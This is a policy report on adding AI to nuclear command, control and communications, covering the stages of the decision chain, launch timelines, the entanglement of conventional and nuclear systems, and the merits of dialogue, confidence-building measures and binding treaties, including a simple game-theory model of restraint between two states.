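# Dialogue or treaties for AI in nuclear command and other high-stakes military systems

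## How AI enters nuclear command, and the instruments states can use to limit it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors and networks that warn a state of nuclear attack, inform its leaders and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. Nine states have, or probably have, nuclear weapons, and each runs some version of NC3. The largest of these states are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from data, to systems inside or next to NC3. Some governments want to manage the danger through sustained talks, some want binding treaties, and some think each state's own rules are enough.

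Automation in nuclear command is much older than the current debate about AI. In the late 1950s, the United States connected its air-defence centres through the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components in today's American system, which had its last big upgrade in the 1980s and which the Pentagon is now replacing piece by piece. The system must meet a requirement known as "always/never": a launch order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. These two demands conflict, because every lock that stops an unauthorised launch is another part that can fail during an authorised one.

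Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the American system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that in China the term refers mainly to command software, while the American definition covers whole infrastructures. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), China's network is simpler and has no Cold War hardware to retrofit, so China can add new technology faster. The account below describes the American system, though secrecy leaves gaps even there.

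### The decision chain

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland then track the missile through space. Proposals for AI at this sensing stage are modest. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and software that would monitor the sensors for readings that suggest a broken instrument. The second could be more useful, because technical failures caused several nuclear false alarms.

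Warning systems raise an alert automatically when sensor data cross a preset threshold, for example by showing a strong heat source or a ballistic path. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States, at least two independent kinds of sensor must agree first. Machine learning is close to being used at this stage, if it isn't already. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to investigate.

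Officers must next assess whether the alert is genuine. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system already merges the raw feeds, and other programs calculate trajectories, impact points and time to impact. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants AI that combines live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports and displays the result within five seconds, preferably two. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026. Each alert must carry a confidence score and may go to an analyst, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated command workflows. The project concerns space and missile threats in general, but such a tool would do the same work that nuclear assessment requires.

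Its weak point would be the training data. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely on simulations. For example, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes how a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks could pick up signs that matter only in the simulation and classify a conventional strike as the prelude to a nuclear one.

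The next stage is advice to the leader. Decision-support software gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Command centres already have programs that set out strike options and their consequences. AI could generate new options as a crisis develops and reorder the target list to match, which planners call adaptive targeting. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces, called AI "central" to modernizing NC3 but insisted that people would keep the final say on nuclear use.

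In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, but states differ on which earlier steps humans must also control.

Transmission begins when the Pentagon's war room turns the president's choice into a coded message. This step is also partly automated, since pre-programmed systems can compose an authenticated order as soon as a person has decided. AI could also route the message through jammed or half-destroyed networks faster than any operator could. Mistakes have happened at this step without AI. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reports an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

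At the execution stage, the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers authenticate the order, unlock the weapons and fire. AI has the least to add here, beyond preparing firing data for officers to approve. But Saltini and colleagues point out that some NC3 components treat a loss of communication as evidence of attack and may set off automated responses. Such a design can remove the human from the chain even without machine learning.

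Analysts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had concluded that integration was very probably under way. Their best evidence is Cotton's statement. They also cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with American nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns research and risk testing rather than command. Salem's *STRATCOM* reported that in the summer of 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI and autonomous systems among the things the Pentagon was integrating as it modernized NC3. Shanahan's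 finding still looks right for launch authority but is now hard to maintain for warning and advice, though neither commander named a particular AI program running inside NC3.

### One attack, in minutes

Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out the American response to a Russian missile attack minute by minute. His timeline assumes that the president wants to fire America's land-based missiles before Russian warheads can destroy them.

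| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile plume | Sensing |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Warning |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and get advisers onto a call | Warning |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one | Advice |
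| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack | Assessment |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Decision |
| 17–17.5 | The president states the choice and proves their identity with a code | Decision |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order | Transmission |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the weapons | Execution |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Execution |
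| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States | |

Launch on warning is a posture that allows nuclear retaliation after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. The idea goes back at least to 1968, when a Strategic Air Command history suggested that firing on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles (National Security Archive, 2019). An article in War on the Rocks dates its adoption as American policy to 1979. Officials in Washington prefer the term "launch under attack", which Su and colleagues consider misleading because the American missiles would already have been launched before anything had exploded.

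Blair puts the president's decision time at seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates of less than ten minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, puts it at two or three at best. The estimates vary with how long the earlier steps take, and AI is attractive because it could shorten those steps. Transmission, authentication and the salvo itself take about nine minutes, and little can shorten them, so any extra time for the president has to come from the first ten minutes. Software that determined the nature of a threat in seconds would help, but less than it may seem, because five of those ten minutes are spent largely on getting the president and advisers onto a call.

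The schedule also shows why an early error does so much harm. The report at minute four determines whether anything else happens, and nobody can recall a launch order once it goes out. In Blair's sequence, the president hears the briefing before the ground radars have detected anything, so the first account of the attack comes from satellites alone. This seems to conflict with the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree before an alert goes out, unless in practice the rule governs the response and not the first telephone call. If Blair is right, faulty software at the infrared stage would affect the briefing, the options and the recommendation, and the radar data could correct the error only by overturning a judgement that senior officers had already given.

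In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack that was not happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm.

Some states would have far less time than Blair's schedule allows. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at targets that included an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He spoke for one side in the conflict and had reason to stress the danger, but the distances are short enough to make his claim plausible. Su and colleagues think this time pressure gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI.

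### Where conventional systems touch nuclear ones

The BrahMos missiles were conventional weapons, but they raised a nuclear alarm because of where they landed and Pakistan's uncertainty about what they carried. Specialists call the general problem entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share launchers, sensors, radio links and command posts. Most American NC3 systems serve both kinds of mission. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes the mixing to convenience, flexibility and lower cost.

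According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and a far larger number of conventional platforms, sensors and networks across all the services feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. A review of AI that covered only systems labelled nuclear would miss most of the places where AI can affect a nuclear decision. The Pentagon is deliberately building more of these connections. Its plan to join the sensors and commanders of every service into one network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to interpret incoming data. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to connect NC3 to that network (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

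Command posts shared by conventional and nuclear forces create a danger in wartime planning. Suppose one nuclear-armed state wants to weaken another's conventional forces early in a war. Human planners would normally check each target for any link to the enemy's nuclear command, since hitting such a site could look like the start of a disarming strike. The Arms Control Association is concerned that planning software built on incomplete data would underestimate this risk and propose the strike anyway. If the weapons that carry out the plan are also partly autonomous, each set of operators may assume that someone else has checked the targets.

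Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after activation, also put pressure on nuclear command, but more slowly. Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers deter a first strike because an enemy cannot find them all. Swarms of cheap reconnaissance drones, together with software that sifts radar and satellite data, might change that, and the Arms Control Association expects the trucks to become vulnerable before the submarines. A state that fears for its launchers can put more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning, so a conventional drone programme in one country can shorten the time for a nuclear decision in another. A stray drone could also accidentally damage a nuclear launcher during a crisis, and the owner could mistake this for the start of an attack.

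Targeting software is already widely used in conventional war. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about AI assessments that nobody checks against the underlying intelligence. How much AI contributed to that strike is still disputed, so it shows what is at stake but does not establish that AI was the cause. Shanahan worries that an image-recognition program or a language model in a staff office may shape an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners who don't know AI had a part in it. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a 2026 study for the British foreign ministry, looked only at non-nuclear command systems and still found the current balance of trends potentially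 destabilising.

### The instruments, from loosest to tightest

States have seven main instruments for limiting AI in nuclear command. Two are forms of dialogue, meaning repeated talks that exchange information and build understandings without binding law. Diplomats call talks among outside experts Track 2, talks that mix experts with officials Track 1.5, and talks among officials Track 1. A confidence-building measure is a practical step, such as a hotline or advance notice of exercises, that lowers the chance of misreading the other side. A political declaration is a public commitment by governments without legal force, and a treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. The strictest treaties include verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps the agreement. The durations in the table are rough ranges from past practice.

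| Instrument | Who is bound | Usual time to reach | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert talks (Track 2 and 1.5) | Nobody | Weeks or months to convene, often years to influence policy | There is nothing to breach; participants can stop coming |
| Official talks (Track 1) | Nobody, apart from any promise to keep meeting | Months, or much longer when relations are bad | Either side can suspend them |
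| Confidence-building measure | The governments taking part, usually by political promise | Months to about two years | Protest, and the other side may stop doing its part |
| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it, politically only | About a year | Criticism and damage to reputation |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Nobody in law; it makes recommendations to all members | One autumn session, if the sponsors have the votes | Criticism, and perhaps a stronger text the next year |
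| Treaty | The states that ratify it | One year to more than ten, then ratification | A legal claim; after a serious breach, other parties may suspend the treaty or leave it |
| Verified treaty | The same, with duties to share data or admit inspectors | As for a treaty, often longer, since the parties must also agree on inspections | Monitors may expose it early; the remedies are the same |

The rows are less evenly spaced than a ranking suggests. A hotline can do more in a crisis than a declaration with fifty signatures, and states can agree on one quickly. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Official talks are easy to stop, and the United States stopped its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Declarations can lose provisions before anyone signs them. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the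 State Department's declaration on military AI contained a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, but that the published text does not mention nuclear weapons.

The UN Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can pass resolutions that bind every member state. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which all have nuclear weapons, can each veto its resolutions.

Treaties differ from the other instruments more in legal status than in enforceability. No court or police force can compel a nuclear-armed state to keep its word, so verification helps by revealing a breach early, which gives the other parties time to respond. Treaties can also expire, as New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, did in February 2026. Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop when they use AI.

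### What it means for a treaty to lag

A treaty lags when the technology or practice it regulates changes faster than the parties can amend it. States can then comply with the text and still do what the drafters wanted to prevent. The delay can arise in three places, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Lag in negotiation is the time between the first talks and the day the rules take effect. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, argue that this lag is a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons developed over decades under government control, whereas private companies lead in AI and the technology may advance while diplomats negotiate. The length of talks varies widely, however. New START took about a year to negotiate, while its predecessor, START I, took nine, from 1982 to 1991. AI talks that took nine years and ended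 in 2026 would have begun before the first GPT model existed.

Definitions lag when a treaty is in force but its words no longer fit what militaries build. This makes "AI" an awkward word to put in a treaty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. The institute published this primer five months after its April 2025 workshop on "novel" AI in NC3, to help clarify what counts as novel. A ban on all AI in NC3 might outlaw alert software that has run since the Cold War, while a ban on a named technique, such as language models, would miss whatever comes next. The term "NC3" is also a problem, because a state could keep its AI in a neighbouring intelligence system and still comply. Wording that names a function, such as authorizing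 a launch, should stay applicable longer than wording that names a technology.

Amendment lag is the time parties take to fix a treaty after they notice a gap in it. An amendment usually requires broad consent and then ratification, and it often binds only the states that accept it. Governments agreed on a protocol restricting land mines in 1980 and strengthened it in 1996, and the new version took effect in December 1998. Drafters can shorten the process by putting technical details in an annex with a lighter amendment procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in such an annex. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, its members voted in November 2019 to add Novichok nerve agents to the list. Even with the lighter procedure, the change took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

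## The case for sustained dialogue

Treaties take years to write and years more to fix, so many specialists want governments to begin by talking, though they don't expect the first rounds to produce an agreed text. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote that an American-Chinese dialogue should lay the groundwork for a common understanding of AI rather than try to negotiate specific outcomes.

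The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on both AI and nuclear risk, emphasizes regular dialogue. The American and Chinese presidents ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement, although the two governments plan to set up an incident channel. Afterwards, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking". In May, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) had given the underlying reason in *Ahead of Beijing*, which is that neither country can manage certain AI risks alone, so working on them together is a strategic choice and not a concession. That paper is about AI that people can no longer oversee or correct, a wider problem than nuclear command.

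In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) of Chatham House, a London research institute, called for renewed strategic stability talks among all nuclear-armed states. These talks aim to remove any reason to strike first, and she wants each government to use them to explain what role it sees for AI in its forces. If the states can't agree on a joint statement, she would accept separate declarations from their leaders that they will not use AI in launch decisions.

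Su and colleagues at SIPRI are more sceptical that governments will give up useful capabilities. They expect states to resist blanket bans, and they consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic while relations are so poor. Under their "pragmatic" programme, nuclear-armed states would identify the features of AI systems they find destabilizing, work out how each could cause problems at each stage of nuclear command, and then take small steps in existing forums.

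### How talks could lower the risk

Talks could give governments a shared vocabulary, lead them to disclose their doctrines, help them clarify matters quickly in a crisis, and educate the specialists who advise leaders.

States need a shared vocabulary for AI in nuclear command. Suppose two presidents both promise human control over nuclear weapons, but one means that a person will authorize any launch, and the other means that people will also check every warning and every target. When the first country installs software that proposes targets, its officials see nothing wrong, while the other country's officials see a broken promise. Agreeing on definitions beforehand would have prevented the quarrel, or at least confined it to talks. The problem exists even within one country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) drew on a table-top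 exercise with American officials and AI specialists. It found that technical and policy people understood trust in an AI system so differently that the two meanings could conflict in a nuclear crisis. It suggested shared testing tools, since two states that measure reliability in the same way can at least compare results.

Disclosing doctrine can ease a rival's fear. A state that cannot see what its rival's software does has to plan for something close to the worst case. It may then add more AI to its own forces or adopt launch on warning, and the rival will notice and may respond in kind. National declarations on where AI is and is not in use could slow this cycle. Some states already publish a surprising amount about how they make nuclear decisions. India has said that only a political council can authorize use, with advice from an executive council, and Russia's 2024 doctrine lists data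 on a missile launch among the factors in the decision. But Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Disclosure also has a limit, because an enemy could use a full account of a warning system to fool it.

In a crisis, talks would help clarify intent. If an autonomous aircraft crosses a border and fires, the other side cannot tell whether a commander ordered this, the software malfunctioned or somebody hacked it. With a hotline, an officer can call and ask. The answer may be a lie, but it gives both governments a reason to wait, and the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) treats time as the most valuable resource in a nuclear crisis. A hotline suits a stray drone or a suspicious exercise, where leaders have hours or days. It could do little within the seven minutes that Blair says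 an American president would have, and nothing within the 30 to 45 seconds that a Pakistani adviser described. Su and colleagues nevertheless single out India and Pakistan as candidates for an AI hotline. For those two countries, most of the benefit would have to come from calls made before anybody fires.

### What scientists, lawyers and officers bring

Learning is the slowest of these effects, and it depends on who attends the dialogue. The European Leadership Network proposes that officials discuss human control over nuclear systems and that outside experts discuss practical ways to assure it.

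AI scientists know how the systems fail. In the 2023 exercise, players fairly easily accepted a hypothetical program that helped to reduce casualties, but argued about another that estimated the risk of escalation. A technical expert then pointed out that the danger depended on how the program was used. A program that suggests a hypothesis for people to check is easier to defend than one whose output is treated as confirmation, even if the code is identical. Scientists can teach each other such things without giving away secrets. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) observe in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that research on safety is largely separate from research on performance, so rivals can share their safety research without sharing the rest.

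That separation is less clear in weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) warns that a rival with better testing will also field better weapons. The exchange looks most attractive for warning systems, where each side benefits if the other's software does not raise false alarms, and much worse for targeting.

Lawyers contribute experience in writing rules for forces that nobody can supervise. CNAS cites maritime prize law, which for centuries governed which ships warships and privateers could attack, how they had to mark their own ships and how they had to treat crews, even when they were out of contact with home. Autonomous vessels are similarly hard to supervise. The most durable rules of war are self-enforcing because breaking them harms the violator. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Lawyers can also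 show governments how to disclose a procedure while keeping its contents secret. The United States encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons but does not share its own reviews.

Officers know what crews will actually do at close quarters. American and Soviet negotiators relied on this knowledge for the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, cited that agreement when he proposed confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI.

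Political scientists have a theory of how specialists change policy. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on "epistemic communities", Haas (1992) described these as networks of specialists with recognized knowledge of a problem. Haas argued that when leaders are uncertain about a technical question, the way specialists present it can shape what the leaders take their country's interest to be. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* applied the idea to nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so leaders drew their expectations from abstract models, which a community of American experts had developed and spread abroad.

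Leaders have just as little experience of an AI-driven nuclear crisis, so experts have a similar opportunity. The Institute for Security and Technology wants a large pool of experts like the one that grew out of the Pugwash scientists' meetings in the Cold War. CNAS adds that participants in unofficial talks sometimes enter government later and take the lessons with them. All of this assumes that governments listen to their experts, because an understanding between American and Chinese scientists achieves little if neither side can reach senior military officers.

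### Confidence-building measures for AI

Shoker and colleagues drew their proposals from a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held for companies, officials and academics. They proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises and attempts to break systems, and shared data and tests. Companies would be responsible for several of these because they build most of the models. CNAS focused on armed forces and noted a drawback to almost every idea. The table combines its proposals with those of Su and colleagues and the European Leadership Network.

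| Measure | What states would do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of principles | Tell each other how they keep people in control of military AI | States can send generalities |
| Notice of exercises | Announce exercises that involve autonomous systems | Covers planned activity only |
| AI hotline | Explain incidents and ask about them | Nobody has to answer |
| Openness about testing | Publish how they test military AI, without technical details | May help a rival to field better weapons |
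| Autonomous incidents agreement | Set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other | Fails if breaking the rules brings a large advantage |
| Markings | Show a machine's degree of autonomy with paint, lights or radio signals | Easy to fake, and easy to misread |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of disputed zones | A state may fear that staying out weakens its claim |
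| Nuclear limits | Declare which nuclear functions AI will not perform | Outsiders cannot see the software |

Compliance with an incidents agreement would be easier to check than compliance with most of the other military measures, because foreign officers can watch how a drone behaves and compare that with the rules, even though they cannot inspect its code. Such rules can still fail, as they did with submarines. Before the First World War, prize law required ships to follow procedures that a submarine could obey only by surfacing and exposing itself to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Su and colleagues suggest a milder model, the voluntary 2014 code for chance encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have all joined.

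The European Leadership Network based its proposals on the Vienna Document, a set of military confidence-building measures among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). OSCE members exchange information about their forces every year, announce large military activities in advance and consult when tension rises. The AI version would start with voluntary exchanges of national principles on human control, notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and a set procedure for AI incidents. It would not involve sharing details of sensitive nuclear systems.

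This adaptation leaves out much of what gave the original its force. The 2011 version's twelve chapters include observation of military activities, limits on them, and verification, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Inspectors can count tanks, but they would learn little from looking at the computer that runs a planning program. In *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, von Arx (2012) also described the original as part of an interlocking web with two treaties, one that limited conventional forces in Europe and one that allowed observation flights. After Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty in 2007, updating the Vienna Document became harder.

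The Vienna Document's later record is mixed. According to another copy of the *Vienna Document* article, by October 2014, during the first year of the war in Ukraine, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification actions in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five in Russia. So the measures did not prevent the fighting, but they still produced information after it began.

Scholars of international relations call such commitments soft law. They judge a rule by how strongly it binds, how precisely it states what to do, and how much authority it gives to an outside body. A rule can be soft in one respect and hard in another. The Vienna Document is precise but only politically binding, while the 2024 American-Chinese statement on human control is vague and non-binding. Governments accept soft rules more readily because they give up less sovereignty and can compromise without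 settling every difference. Soft rules also suit a technology whose future nobody can predict, since a state can agree to one without being stuck with it later. Shoker and colleagues make the same case for AI measures, which a few states can adopt, revise or drop without a full negotiation.

But soft rules can lag too. The Vienna Document's members did not have to ratify updates, but they still had to agree on them. The 1999 text lists earlier versions from 1992 and 1994 (CVCE, 2005). After 1999, updates stalled, and the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes the 2011 edition as the end of an 11-year deadlock.

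### A game with two states

Non-binding rules work best when each side wants to follow them as long as the other does. Whether AI in nuclear command meets this condition depends on how much a state gains by breaking the rules while the other side follows them. A simple game-theory model makes this dependence precise.

Two rival states each choose to restrain or integrate AI. In a scenario from the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), restraint means that AI may help with logistics and readiness but may not recommend or change nuclear targets on its own. Each cell below gives State A's payoff, then State B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

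| | B restrains | B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A integrates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best when both show restraint. A state that integrates AI alone gets ahead, but it also faces its own software's errors and a frightened rival, so its payoff is 3. If both integrate AI, neither gains an edge and both run the added risk. A state that shows restraint alone falls behind and receives nothing.

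Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. A's average payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from integration, so A restrains only if *p* is above 2/3. At 50 per cent, integration is better (2.5 against 2), while at 80 per cent restraint is better (3.2 against 2.8). If talks raise A's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, A switches from integration to restraint, even though neither side's weapons or aims have changed.

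Practical measures can also lower the threshold. If notices and incident reports reveal a rival's programme early enough for the restrained state to catch up, and this raises the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1, then A needs to believe only that B is more likely than not to restrain.

If that payoff returns to 0 and the reward for integrating alone rises from 3 to 5, integration pays 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if A is certain that B will restrain, it prefers 5 to 4. B reasons the same way, so both integrate and get 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, while the earlier version is called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

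Repetition offers a narrow way out of the prisoner's dilemma. If the states face the choice repeatedly, and each would respond to a breach by integrating AI permanently, a state that cheats gains one point once and loses two in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice for any state that values the next round at more than a third of the present one. But this works only if states can detect a breach, and a breach in nuclear software may be invisible.

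Most supporters of dialogue believe that the United States and China are in the trust dilemma. Edelman, speaking on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said that anxiety about AI and unintended conflict unites the two countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues formally that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if the other did.

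Sceptics see AI competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks fear of falling further behind the United States drives China's AI priorities more than fear of dangerous models does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone always loses by this measure. But the formula leaves out accidents, which is a serious omission in nuclear command because one country's false alarm can kill people in both.

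Supporters of binding treaties often accept that cheating is tempting and want inspections and penalties to reduce the temptation. *The Manhattan Trap* questions whether any realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when a state's survival is at stake. Some who prefer national rules think that neither version of the game applies to launch authority. They reason that if handing it to a machine is foolish whatever the rival does, a state will refrain without any talks. Shanahan took that kind of position in 2019, while still in the military, when he rejected the idea of an automatic American retaliation system.

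Much of this disagreement may come from treating AI as one thing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Military systems seem to divide the same way. States would give up little by agreeing never to build autonomous nuclear-armed weapons, which Su and colleagues believe no country yet operates. But a state that alone had software for finding submarines might threaten its rival's ability to retaliate. Su and colleagues cite an American, British and Australian test in December 2023 of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Talks about autonomous nuclear-armed weapons have a much better chance of succeeding than talks about submarine-finding software.

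### Objections to dialogue

Critics of dialogue say that states can promise restraint without meaning it, and the game supports this objection more than advocates of dialogue might like. Even in the trust dilemma, a state that has secretly decided to integrate gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if it doesn't. It will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends, and a sensible rival will learn nothing from the promise. Statements are informative only when somebody can check them or when lying carries a penalty. This is a strong objection to general declarations but a weaker one to notices of exercises, because a rival can check whether an exercise takes place as announced, and a long run of accurate notices is some evidence that the next one will be accurate.

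A state might also use talks to buy time for a build-up. A dialogue does not require anyone to stop work, so a state that keeps its programmes running while it talks loses little. The danger is that one side slows down because it trusts the process. CNAS thinks democracies may be more exposed to this, since their bureaucracies tend to comply with what their governments sign. Scepticism about American-Chinese talks is common even among people who favour them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) backed putting AI on the agenda of the May summit in Beijing but still called the doubts about official dialogue appropriate.

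Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, objects to the way many colleagues want to hold the talks. Vague discussion of AI's revolutionary effects could feed the arms race it is meant to calm. In existing nuclear forums, governments could also block progress on AI over older disputes, much as Russia refused arms control talks because of the war in Ukraine. Rand would prefer a new forum that includes AI specialists and starts with a modest topic, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification. Su and colleagues agree about modest topics but think a dedicated forum is out of reach. Rand's advice would probably lead to more useful work, while theirs would probably make it easier to get governments to meet at all.

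Governments also tend to cancel talks when they need them most. Washington and Beijing announced a presidential phone link in 1998, as War on the Rocks recounts, yet their defence chiefs went almost 18 months without speaking directly before April 2024, according to Improve the News' *US China Defense Chiefs Hold First Talks in Months*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, think better design can help. They find that American-Chinese talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Their model is the military maritime consultations that began in 1998. A similar body for AI would agree on definitions, exchange information, set procedures for reporting incidents and review each one afterwards.

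The maritime model also gives reason for modest expectations, since CNAS notes that dangerous encounters between American and Chinese ships and aircraft continued despite it. Border agreements between India and China likewise did not stop their soldiers from fighting in the Himalayas in 2020. But both armies mostly kept earlier promises not to use firearms, which CNAS believes limited deaths.

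## The case for binding treaties

Most people who want a binding treaty on AI in nuclear command also want governments to talk. They think talks alone are not enough, because a government can drop an informal understanding without notice or explanation.

### The Rome Declaration and its allies

Their best-known statement is the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. It came from an assembly on AI and nuclear war that met in July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's traditional summer retreat. More than 200 people took part. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) lists 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, former heads of state and government, and 20 AI leaders, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and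 Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon, were among those who signed the declaration.

To keep meaningful human control, they want governments to agree on a treaty that bans "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control, and launch systems". They also wrote that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. In their view, nuclear-armed states should review how vulnerable their forces are to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI, give leaders more time to decide, and move away from launch on warning.

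The signatories did not define "reckless", and no government will describe its own programme that way, so a state could sign such a treaty and carry on as before. Without the word, the ban would be so broad that it could cover alert software already in use. Negotiators would have to replace "reckless" with a list of forbidden acts.

Clarke (2026) recalls in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that a similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier had called, among other things, for more "cooperative dialogue" on AI. The European Leadership Network considers the Chicago text more specific than the Rome one on how to maintain human control and preserve decision time. Some of the Rome organisers want to go much further than a treaty on AI. In IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the physicians' group that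 helped to start the assembly, said that AI integration is well under way and cannot be reversed, so the weapons themselves must be abolished. Her argument implies that the treaty the assembly asked for comes too late, but armed forces can remove software, at least while they still have people who can do the work without it.

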